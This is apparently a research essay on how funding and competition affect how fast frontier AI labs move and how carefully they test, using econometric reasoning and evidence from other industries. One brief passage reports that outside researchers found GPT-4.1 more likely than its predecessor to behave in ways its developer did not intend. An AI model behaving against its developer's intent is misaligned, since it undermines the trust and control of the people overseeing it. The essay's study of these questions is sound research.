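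The growth of training compute may soon slow even if money stays easy. Labs have been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Labs could respond by using more chips at once, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year. If the growth of training compute slowed in 2028 after a market crash, researchers could easily attribute the slowdown to the crash even if it would have happened anyway.

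### From money to model

The compute used to train a new model often depends on money that the lab or its partners raised years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If a lab raised money for one in December 2026, it would be ready around January 2029. A six-month training run would then end in July, and two months of final training and testing would put the release in September 2029, nearly three years after the lab raised the money.

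The delay can be much shorter. A lab that rents chips in an existing data centre could start training within weeks of raising money, and a lab can use the first part of a new site while builders finish the rest. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI announced the Stargate programme in January 2025 and gave the first customers access to the model about 20 months later, in September 2026. But construction in Texas had already begun in 2024, so 20 months isn't a reliable measure of the delay.

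Because of these delays, we should look for the effects of a crash at different times in different measures. A lab can cut a price, bring forward a launch or shorten testing within weeks, and it can cancel some experiments within months. The size of its models may not change for a couple of years, as Todd noted.

### Testing time

Testing time is the time between a model being ready to evaluate and its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut it from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) linked the cut to concerns about a race to build powerful AI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless. Windows Central added that the short deadlines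 applied to outside groups as well as OpenAI's own safety staff. All three outlets were retelling the Financial Times report, so they add no evidence to it.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The point about automation is reasonable, since software might finish in one night tests that would take ten people a month, and the shorter testing time would not make the model less safe. But automation helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of yet, and it doesn't explain why testers thought they had too little time. GPT-4 is also an unusual baseline, because it was far ahead of earlier models and had no close rival when it came out.

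Later disclosures haven't settled the matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote the same month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. Three days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a document in which a lab describes how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Two outside research teams then found signs that GPT-4.1 was more likely than its predecessor to behave in ways its developer did not intend.

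Even a detailed system card seldom says when the final model was ready, so outsiders usually can't calculate testing time. Public dates are a poor substitute. OpenAI showed o3 to the public on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. That gap overstates the testing time, because OpenAI was still working on the model and outside testers had far less time with the version that came out. Epoch AI's table includes results from pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, so at least some outsiders had early access. But the table lists those results under the launch date, 23 April 2026, so we can't tell how early the access was.

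A lab can also be careful in ways that take no extra time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass questions on some dangerous topics to the less capable Opus 4.8. If one lab tested a model for two weeks and restricted it heavily, while another tested for two months and restricted nothing, testing time alone would make the second lab look more careful.

### When a government checks models first

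In 2026 the US government began to influence release dates directly. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. This also makes cadence harder to calculate, since we could date Fable 5 to 9 June or 1 July.

By August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes this plan and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models across the industry. Siegler notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had also been holding models back voluntarily.

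When a government must approve models before release, the time from finished model to release no longer shows how long the lab chose to test. Suppose a lab tests a model for 20 days and releases it. The next year it tests a similar model for only 10 days and then waits 30 days for government approval. The time from finished model to release has doubled to 40 days, while the lab's own testing has halved. The wait might still make the public safer, if the government's testers are good, but it doesn't measure how the lab responds to competition. A required review also makes labs look more alike, because the slowest and the fastest both have to wait. A lab in a hurry might submit its model before its own staff have finished testing it.

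Researchers can deal with this by recording the lab's testing and the government's review separately. They also need separate dates for limited and general release. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports, for example, that the model went to selected organisations first, with wider access due in the following days. If governments allow limited releases before they finish a review, that gap could grow to months. A lab's own researchers can use the model in the meantime to build the next one, so a delayed release doesn't necessarily mean slower development.

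### Prices and rankings

Competition usually pushes prices down, so its intensity could be measured by how quickly a given level of capability gets cheaper. In *The AI Colander*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (July 2026) put the fall at roughly tenfold a year. Prices can also fall quickly within one company. Anthropic's Opus 5 came out 45 days after Fable 5 and offered nearly the same capability at half the price. In September, Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as matching Fable 5.1 on most work and costing 40 percent less to run than Opus 5.

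Falling costs explain some of the tenfold drop in price. If chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, the same calculations cost about a third less after a year. The rest of the drop, a factor of almost seven, has to come from more efficient models or lower profit margins. Lower margins are the clearest sign of competition, but rivalry can also force a lab to pass on savings it would rather keep. Outsiders rarely know what it costs a lab to answer a query, so they can't easily separate these effects. "Nearly the same capability" is also the seller's judgement, and a model that does well on common tasks may fall short on the hardest ones.

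Pricing may respond to funding more directly than anything else a lab does. A lab with generous investors can sell below cost to win customers, but may have to stop when the money runs out. If prices rose after a crash, that would be evidence that investors had been paying for part of the price competition. It would not show whether the labs had slowed development of their next models.

Competition looks more intense when measured by turnover at the top of the rankings. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. After GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Tunguz gives a similar figure of 41 days.

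The Decoder points out that this could mean competition has become fiercer or that GPT-4 was exceptional. Short leads may also reflect how close the scores are. In June 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Fable 5 a score of 161.0, with uncertainty ranges of about 11 or 12 points that overlapped almost completely. When scores are this close, small measurement errors can determine which model ranks first. A model can also lose its place to a newer one from the same lab. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored its own GPT-5.4 Pro by more than three points, which is evidence of OpenAI's progress but reveals little about its rivals.

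Turnover in the lead can even fall when competition gets tougher. If one lab responds to a threat by investing so heavily that nobody can catch it, its lead will last longer. The gap between the best model and the best model from any other lab is therefore more informative than the number of times the leader changes.

### Changes to safety commitments

Most large labs publish rules about which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. A researcher can compare each new version with the last and record whether every changed clause is stricter, looser or unclear. Two people should do this separately, because the judgements are often difficult.

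OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is unusually direct in linking its requirements to competition. It allows the company to adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Under this clause, one lab's caution can still depend on another's, much as players in the race experiment copied their rivals' unsafe choices.

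Labs revise these documents only occasionally, so a crash might begin and end between two versions. Some changes have nothing to do with rivals. A lab may drop a test because it didn't work, or add a rule because the law now requires it. Looser wording doesn't prove conduct has got worse, and a lab under pressure can keep a strict rule but interpret it leniently. Changes to the rules are most useful when combined with evidence of what the lab did at its next launch.

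### A small set of measures

Four measures would cover most of what a test of the capital-accelerant hypothesis needs. Two concern speed and two concern care.

| Measure | What it shows | How soon it could respond to tighter money |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in each lab's best capability score | Speed of progress, however many models the lab releases | Several months to three years |
| Computing power used for research and training | Effort towards future models | Months for rented chips, two years or more for new sites |
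| Tests completed and days of access for outside testers, excluding government review | Care before release | Weeks |
| Loosened safety rules and launches that break existing ones | Willingness to accept more risk | Weeks for launches, months for rules |

The number of tests is useful alongside the number of days spent testing because automation can reduce the days without reducing the testing. If a lab's capability score starts to rise faster while its testers still complete every test, better tools or more computing power could explain the change, even if the lab's attitude to its rivals is the same. If testers instead lose a week whenever a competitor announces a launch, rivalry is the more likely cause. A fall in research computing while testing stays the same would suggest that the lab had slowed down without becoming more or less careful.

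Data on how much care labs take are the hardest to get. Labs could fill much of this gap by publishing four dates in every system card: when the final model was ready, when outside testers received it, when any government review began and when it ended. Until they do, speed will be measured much better than care, and a study could easily find that tighter money slowed the labs down but miss that they also cut testing.

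## Why does a link between funding and speed prove so little?

Funding and speed could rise together even if money had no effect on speed, because a striking new model raises expectations about what AI can do, which both attracts investors and spurs on rival labs. A researcher with perfect records of funding and speed would probably find that labs move faster when money is plentiful, but could not tell from that pattern alone whether the money was the cause.

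Some evidence supports both halves of this story. Financial conditions eased throughout 2025, and the BIS's *Progress and peril* attributes this to a surge in investors' appetite for risk, driven by optimism about AI. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, a University of Virginia economist, said that people in San Francisco were redirecting tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they expected something like another industrial revolution soon.

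### How large the error could be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra unit of funding raises a lab's speed by 0.2, and each extra unit of optimism about AI raises its speed by 0.5 even if funding stays the same. Funding equals optimism plus noise, meaning everything else that affects funding, such as an investor's losses in another industry. Optimism has a variance of 1 and the noise 0.25, so funding has a variance of 1.25.

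A simple regression fits a straight line to the data on funding and speed and reports its slope. With a true effect β and an effect of optimism γ, the slope is

β + γ × Cov(funding, optimism) / Var(funding) = 0.2 + 0.5 × 1/1.25 = 0.6.

The covariance is 1 because funding rises one for one with optimism. When funding is one unit higher, optimism is on average 0.8 units higher, which adds 0.4 to speed. The researcher would estimate funding's effect at three times its true size.

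Collecting more data of the same kind would make the estimated slope more precise, but it wouldn't remove the bias. The slope would be 0.4 if funding had no effect, and it would still be positive, at 0.2, if extra funding slowed labs down by 0.2. A positive link could therefore appear whether money speeds labs up, slows them down or does nothing.

The error shrinks when more of the variation in funding has nothing to do with AI, which is why natural experiments are valuable. If the noise had a variance of 4, the slope would be 0.3, much closer to the truth.

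When studying how careful labs are, the error could go in either direction. A striking model might make rivals cut their tests to catch up, or alarm them into testing for longer. In the second case, easy money would appear to make labs more careful even if it had no effect on them.

### Which came first?

Investors also respond to speed itself, by funding labs that are already fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose more than fivefold in the five months to May 2026, while it was releasing models every few weeks, and investors had good reason to pay for that record when it sold shares in November. This reverse causation would make well-funded labs look fast even if expectations about AI in general never changed.

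Labs can spend in expectation of new funds, so funding can speed up their work before the money arrives. This makes the usual test, which checks whether funding or speed rose first, less reliable. Anthropic, for example, filed the first papers for its share sale in June, five months before the sale, which was long enough to hire staff and sign leases before it had the money.

Suppose a lab's capability score has been rising by 10 points a year. The lab learns that a large funding round is likely, starts spending and speeds up to 13 points a year. The round closes five months later and the lab continues at 13. A study that compares the months just before and after the closing date finds no effect, although the money caused the whole increase.

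A researcher who looks further back sees speed rise before the money arrives, which is also the pattern that reverse causation produces. The dates alone don't show whether the lab's speed attracted the money or the prospect of money caused the speed. Knowing when the lab first counted on the funding round would help, but outsiders seldom know this. A more revealing case would be a round that a lab expected and then lost because its investor had troubles unrelated to the lab.

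### Why controlling for capability does not cure it

Comparing labs whose models are equally capable doesn't solve this problem, because capability affects funding, but funding also affects it. Labs use money to buy computing power and build better models, so if we compare a newly rich lab only with labs whose models are just as good, we discard the improvement that the money bought. Economists call a variable like capability a bad control.

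A bad control can even reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose investors hand out money by lottery, so optimism plays no part. Each lab's capability equals its funding plus its researchers' talent, which nobody can measure. Its speed equals 0.2 times its funding plus 0.5 times its talent. A simple regression of speed on funding correctly estimates the effect of funding as 0.2, because the lottery makes funding unrelated to talent.

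Now suppose the researcher controls for capability. If two labs have equal capability, the one with one more unit of funding must have one unit less talent. Its speed is therefore 0.3 lower (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3), and the researcher concludes that money slows labs down.

Capability scores from before the lab raised the money are safer to use, since the new money is less likely to have affected them. But investors also know things that aren't in public scores, such as sales figures and how unreleased models performed in demonstrations, so these scores only partly control for investors' optimism. Earlier scores also depend on earlier funding. A new data centre takes about two years to build, so a lab's score in 2026 partly reflects money it raised in 2024. Controlling for that score would hide part of the effect of several years of easy money.

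Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient's health influences the treatment and the treatment then influences the patient's health. The standard methods for handling this require data on whatever affects both treatment and outcome at each stage, and AI labs do not publish enough data to use them.

### Trying to measure expectations

Because expectations cause the problem, a researcher might try to control for them directly. Forecasts are the most convenient way to measure them because some change daily. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, to sort 30 AI model release dates into good and bad news about the pace of progress. They counted a date as bad news if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved later, which happened on 13 of the dates.

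Forecasts moved differently on another Metaculus question, which asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. The probability fell around only one of those 13 dates and rose around three. But it was above 95 percent from autumn 2023 onwards, so it had little room to rise further.

Surveys are less frequent, and the answers depend on who is asked. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites one in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. We would want the views of the people who fund labs and the people who run them. Trends in benchmark scores are more objective, but a lab's staff may know about an advance months before it appears in public scores, and using the scores brings back the bad-control problem.

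Controlling for an imperfect proxy removes only part of the error. In the first invented example, suppose the proxy equals optimism plus an unrelated measurement error with variance v. The estimated effect of funding is 0.2 + 0.5 × 4/(5 + 1/v).

| Share of the proxy's variance that reflects optimism | Estimated effect of funding (truth: 0.2) |
|---|---|
| No proxy used | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
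| 95% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

Even with a proxy that is 80 percent accurate, the estimate is twice the true effect, because funding is itself a good indicator of optimism and the regression attributes to funding whatever optimism the proxy misses. The table's figures hold only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to funding. They might not be, since forecasters may move their predicted dates earlier when they hear that a lab has raised a huge sum.

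### Why interest rates are not safely external

Another approach is to look for changes in financing that AI did not cause. Interest rates seem like a good candidate, because central banks set them based on inflation and employment, not the plans of a few labs. If higher rates reduced the labs' funding and had no other connection with their speed, rates could serve as an instrument for funding.

However, expectations about AI may affect interest rates too. Chow and colleagues argued that if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise sharply. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With fewer savings on offer, borrowers must pay more. In the simplest case this gives the Ramsey rule,

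r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. A risk of extinction works like greater impatience. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Chow and colleagues compared professional growth forecasts with interest rates in many countries. In data from inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of expected growth. But expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates over time, so much of that variation came from other factors.

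They also acknowledged that rates might not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, or if new products keep extra spending as valuable as ever. Uncertainty about growth pushes rates down, because people save in case things go badly. Wachter and Wachter use AI companies' capital spending to infer expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk, yet the risk-free rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point.

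Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields on US government bonds moved around AI releases. The July 2026 version of their study covers releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, using a regression to separate overlapping windows. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases that Metaculus forecasters had treated as good news.

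To test whether the fall in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the fall was statistically significant in a window of 15 days either side (p = 0.039) but not in the 30-day window (p = 0.132). Yields started falling 10 to 15 days before the releases, perhaps because outside testers already had the models, though other news could also be responsible.

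Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models, including 23 open ones that anyone can download. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one, so the combined effect was near zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that forecasters took as good news and those they took as bad.

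The size of the effect also depends on the method. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimated changes in the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, in three-day windows around 26 releases. Their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points across all the windows, or only about 0.01 points per release. Over the whole period since 2020, the same estimates rose by about a full point, which AI news did not explain.

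In a standard asset-pricing model, the fall in yields on good news about AI implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or made an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One, from Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), is that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than government spending and so make government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

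Theory doesn't settle the direction either. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), expecting transformative AI substantially raises interest rates before it arrives. In a later Maresca model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), optimism raises the real rate while firms are building, but a successful boom ends with a lower real rate.

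This uncertainty matters because even a weak link between AI optimism and interest rates can badly bias the estimate. The first invented example shows this if all the noise in funding comes from interest rates. If rates had nothing to do with AI, using them as an instrument would recover the true effect, 0.2. If each unit of optimism also made borrowing 0.1 units cheaper, the estimate would be 0.34. If it made borrowing 0.1 units more expensive, the estimate would be −0.13, and money would appear to slow labs down.

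AI companies' borrowing can also affect interest rates. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that demand for capital from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft was probably already pushing rates up, and mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years, though he thought efforts to fight inflation more likely explained most of the rise.

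Even central bankers' views of the right interest rate now depend on AI. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity and expects AI to push it up further. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. When officials hold such views, their rate decisions are hard to treat as unrelated to AI. The problem should be smaller for the rate rises of 2022, most of which came before ChatGPT's release.

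### Rivals react too

Researchers could compare a lab whose funding changed with a rival whose funding did not. This would remove any influence that affected both equally, including shared optimism. But the comparison works only if the first lab's funding does not affect the rival, and in a race it probably does. Economists call such effects on the comparison group spillovers.

The contest model shows how rivals' responses distort the result. In the example with five labs, a funding limit on two of them lowered their effort by 6 each, and the other three each raised theirs by 2.5. A difference-in-differences study would subtract the second change from the first and report an effect of −8.5. Applying that figure to both limited labs would suggest that the industry's total effort fell by 17, when it actually fell by 4.5.

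With only two labs, the study would instead underestimate the effect. The limited lab's effort fell by 9 and its rival's by 1, so the study would report an effect of only −8. The researcher would need to know how rivals respond to tell whether the estimate was too large or too small.

Spillovers can also hide the fact that labs have become less careful. Suppose new money leads one lab to cut its testing from 30 days to 20, and its rival does the same to avoid falling behind. A study comparing the two labs would find no effect, even though the money led both to test for 10 fewer days. In the race experiment, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after a rival had made one, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

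Funding one lab can affect its rivals even if they don't deliberately react. A lab with new money may hire away their researchers or outbid them for chips and power, which slows them down and makes the funded lab look faster by comparison. Its success may also persuade investors to back the rivals. A comparison between labs would have to account for these effects, and even then it would mainly show what happens when one lab gets more money than another. The capital-accelerant hypothesis is also about what happens when money gets easier for all labs at once.

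## What happened in other industries when funding changed?

Other industries have been through many more booms and crashes than frontier AI has, and in some of them funding changed for reasons that had little to do with the technology. Most research on these episodes is about innovation, with much less about rivalry and only a few studies of whether firms become careless when money is short.

### Interest rates and research

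US interest rates provide the broadest evidence, but they are hard to use because the Federal Reserve tends to raise rates when the economy is strong, which is when firms spend more on research anyway. *Monetary Policy and Innovation* (Ma and Zimmermann, 2023) therefore uses a measure of interest-rate shocks that Christina and David Romer developed. The shock is the part of the Fed's intended rate change at each meeting that its own economic forecasts don't explain. If similar forecasts normally led to a rise of 0.25 percentage points and the Fed chose 0.75, the shock was 0.5 percentage points.

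Ma and Zimmermann tracked innovation for several years after the shocks of 1969 to 2007, controlling for earlier growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. They scaled their results to a tightening shock of one percentage point.

| Measure | Largest fall | When |
|---|---|---|
| National investment in intellectual property, including research and development (R&D) | About 1% | Within 2 years |
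| R&D spending by public companies | About 3% | After 2 to 3 years |
| Venture capital investment | About 25% | Within 3 years |
| Patent filings in important new technologies | About 9% | After 3 to 4 years |
| Index of patents weighted by economic value | About 9% | After 2 to 3 years |

The fall in venture capital is by far the largest but one of the least certain, because historical records of venture deals are noisy. Patent filings outside the important technologies fell only about half as much as those within them, and total patents showed no clear response. A technology counted as important if companies mentioned it often in calls with investors between 2002 and 2019. The 9 percent fall may therefore reflect how fast firms adopted technologies that later became popular, more than how fast anyone invented them.

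A bigger problem for our purposes is that a rate rise reduces demand as well as making funding scarce, so new products earn less and firms have less reason to develop them. Ma and Zimmermann found signs of both effects. Both large and small public companies patented less, and since large companies usually have plenty of money, weak demand is the likelier reason for their decline. But investment in early-stage start-ups also fell, and many of those had nothing to sell yet, which suggests investors had become less willing to take risks.

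Ma and Zimmermann's comparison with tax rises makes demand look more important. Venture investment also fell by about 25 percent after a tax rise worth 1 percent of GDP. A tax rise does not in itself make credit scarce, so weak demand might also explain much of the fall after a rate rise. The comparison is imperfect because some taxes discourage investors directly, but we still can't attribute the whole 25 percent fall after a rate rise to tighter financing.

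*Beyond the short run* (2025) also found a decline in Europe, using firm-level data to study the European Central Bank's rate increase from 0 to 4.5 percent during 2022 and 2023. Firms cut their innovation spending by 20 percent on average, and the cuts persisted over the medium term. That is about 4.4 percent for each percentage point, slightly more than Ma and Zimmermann found for R&D. But the bank was responding to high inflation, and firms were also paying much more for energy, so the 20 percent probably includes some of the effects of both.

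### Young firms depend on investors more than old ones

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, looked more directly at the supply of money by studying American high-tech firms, which fund R&D from two volatile sources, cash flow and share sales. Young firms' R&D rose and fell with both sources, while mature firms' R&D showed no significant response. The effect on young firms was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s R&D boom.

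This is some of the strongest support for the spending link, but the variation in funding came from the firms' own cash flow and share sales rather than an outside event. A promising design for a new chip, for example, can make it easier for a firm to sell shares and also make the firm want to spend more on R&D. The contrast with mature firms is weak evidence against this explanation, since good opportunities should raise their R&D too. It would be weaker still if the best opportunities of the 1990s went mainly to young firms, which is plausible for the internet.

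The type of finance also seems to matter. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that access to stock markets was particularly important for R&D, whereas the development of credit markets had no effect on R&D and only a modest effect on investment in physical assets. Research makes poor collateral because a lender can't repossess a failed experiment as it could a machine. But frontier labs run their experiments on expensive chips, which lenders will accept as collateral, so loans can fund part of their research. A fall in share prices might therefore threaten a lab's research salaries while its chip loans continue, and a credit squeeze might do the reverse.

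### What start-ups do with easy money

Venture capital booms show what happens when investors have more money than usual to invest. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by the number of other start-ups that received their first funding in the same quarter.

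Start-ups from a busy quarter (the 75th percentile of activity) had a 35 percent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20 percent for those from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile). Yet the start-ups from busy quarters that did reach the stock market were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed, against an average of roughly $300 million. They also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors were backing riskier and more original companies. If investors had only become less choosy, the successes should have been smaller too.

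An exciting new technology could both attract money and encourage risky start-ups, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount raised by leveraged buyout funds five to eight quarters earlier as an instrument. Buyout funds use borrowed money to buy established companies, often in old industries, and rarely invest in new technology. But pension funds and university endowments tend to set one total for their investment in private companies, so money reaches buyout funds and venture funds at similar times. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used only the variation connected with buyout funds, their estimates became larger.

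The instrument works only if buyout fundraising has no other connection with the risks start-ups take two years later. Cheap debt and general optimism help buyout funds and could easily last longer than two years. The pattern could also have another explanation, since a busy quarter produces more rivals as well as more money. If twelve start-ups enter a market with room for two, most will fail and the two winners may become very large. In that case, easy money would have created a race, which is closer to what people fear in AI than a taste for bold experiments.

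Experienced investors also contributed to the booms. In *Venture Capital Investment Cycles*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found that between 1975 and 1998, when stock-market signals improved, the venture capitalists with the most experience in an industry increased their investments more than others did. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, the larger successes also came mainly from experienced investors.

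### The pension rule of 1979

A change in pension rules gave economists a clearer event to study. A 1974 law required American pension trustees to invest prudently, and most of them avoided venture funds for fear of breaking it. In June 1979 the Department of Labor adopted a more flexible interpretation, which opened venture capital to a large pool of savings. *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) used this change, among other methods, to study patents in 20 American industries over three decades.

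"Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation" (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) found that industries patented significantly more when venture investment rose. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3 percent of corporate R&D spending, but by the paper's estimates it may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. If so, a dollar of venture capital produced almost three times as many innovations as a dollar of corporate R&D.

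The timing of the rule was not entirely accidental, because the National Venture Capital Association had lobbied relentlessly for it (Financial History, 2023). If venture capitalists lobbied because they saw a wave of inventions coming, patents might have risen even under the old rule. But they had a simpler reason to lobby, since their funding had almost disappeared in the mid-1970s. Other changes around the same time are harder to dismiss as explanations for the rise in patents. For example, Congress cut capital gains tax in 1978, which gave people an extra reason to start companies as well as to invest in them.

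Later research confirmed the effect on patents but cast doubt on what the patents were worth. Ueda and Hirukawa, in *Venture Capital and Industrial ''Innovation''*, found that the effect grew stronger during the boom of the late 1990s, but they did not find the same benefit for total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. According to a VoxEU column, venture capital did raise labour productivity in their study. This could happen if firms bought more equipment per worker without learning to use it any better. The column also cites studies of Taiwan and of groups of countries that did find productivity gains, so the American result may not hold everywhere.

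Cause and effect may also run the other way. In *Venture Capital and Innovation* (2011), Hirukawa and Ueda studied whether venture investment or innovation came first in American manufacturing. They found that productivity growth often came before a rise in first-time venture investments, with little evidence of the reverse. A year after venture investment rose, productivity growth and patenting tended to be lower. The order of events can mislead, as it can with AI labs, but the result fits the worry that technical progress attracts money more than money produces progress.

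Hirukawa and Ueda suggest several reasons why innovation might fall after an investment. Plentiful money might make managers overconfident, or a crash might follow the boom. Venture capitalists might push a company to sell what it has already invented. Studies of German and Italian firms fit this last explanation, because sales grew quickly and patenting slowed after the firms received venture funding.

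### More output or higher prices?

Extra money can't speed up a race if it only makes the same things cost more. In *Money chasing deals*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) found that venture funds paid higher prices for stakes in new companies when more money flowed into the funds. This held when they compared similar companies, controlled for stock-market prices and used flows into buyout funds as an instrument for flows into venture funds. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture activity. The higher prices did not appear related to the companies' eventual success, which suggests that investors were competing for a limited number of good deals.

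That finding is compatible with the larger successes that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found, because a boom can make the few successful companies bigger without raising the proportion that succeed. It also matters which price rises. If a start-up needs $10 million and investors value it at $40 million before they invest, they receive 20 percent of the company. If abundant funding raises that valuation to $90 million, they receive 10 percent. The start-up has $10 million to spend either way, so the higher valuation itself wastes nothing, though founders who keep more of the company may decide to raise more.

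More funding can raise the price of inputs without speeding up research. Suppose five labs employ the only 1,000 people who can do a certain type of research, and investors double every lab's salary budget. The labs can bid salaries up to twice their old level, but they can't add to the total number of researchers, so the research goes no faster until more people have trained.

Evidence from start-ups lies between these cases. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, studied local shocks to the supply of venture capital that were plausibly unrelated to the start-ups there. More money led start-ups to hire more people, so it did not only raise salaries. But the new jobs didn't last as long, and workers who took them were more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years. The scientists and engineers among them also gained seniority more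 slowly over the following two to five years. Some of the extra hiring probably did little lasting good for innovation.

The computer disk-drive industry shows that real growth and wasteful investment can happen together. *Short-Term America Revisited* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) reports that nineteen disk-drive companies received venture funding in the early 1980s, with two-thirds of the investments made in 1982 and 1983. Industry sales grew from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, but the average publicly traded disk-drive company lost 68 percent of its value between October 1983 and December 1984. Investors seem to have valued each company as if it would have the market largely to itself.

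Gompers and Lerner argue that venture capital does less for innovation during booms, when too much money goes to fashionable sectors, and that a moderate downturn may therefore do little harm. This seems to conflict with Ueda and Hirukawa's finding that venture capital's effect on patents grew stronger during the late 1990s boom. Both could be right if firms in a boom file many patents for similar ideas, which would also explain why productivity did not improve.

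Hoberg and Phillips (2008), in *Real and Financial Industry Booms and Busts*, looked for the same pattern across many industries. They separated competitive industries from concentrated ones, in which a few firms have most of the sales. In competitive industries, high levels of new financing tended to come before a fall in profits. An increase in financing of one standard deviation (a fairly typical variation) preceded a 5.5 percent decline in operating cash flow, and a similar increase in the industry's stock-market valuation preceded a 3 percent decline. In concentrated industries, the relationship was weak and usually not statistically significant.

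Hoberg and Phillips's explanation is that each firm sees the same opportunity and invests before its rivals can, without allowing for how much the rivals' investments will reduce everyone's profits. Stock-market analysts made the same mistake and forecast earnings that were too high. Changes in risk explained some of the poor share returns after booms, but not most of those in the industries with the highest valuations. The pattern also held with the internet boom excluded from the data.

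Hoberg and Phillips did not have an outside event that changed funding, so they can't show that the money caused the bust. An industry might attract investors just as a good spell was about to end anyway. They controlled for the tendency of unusually high profits to fall back, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

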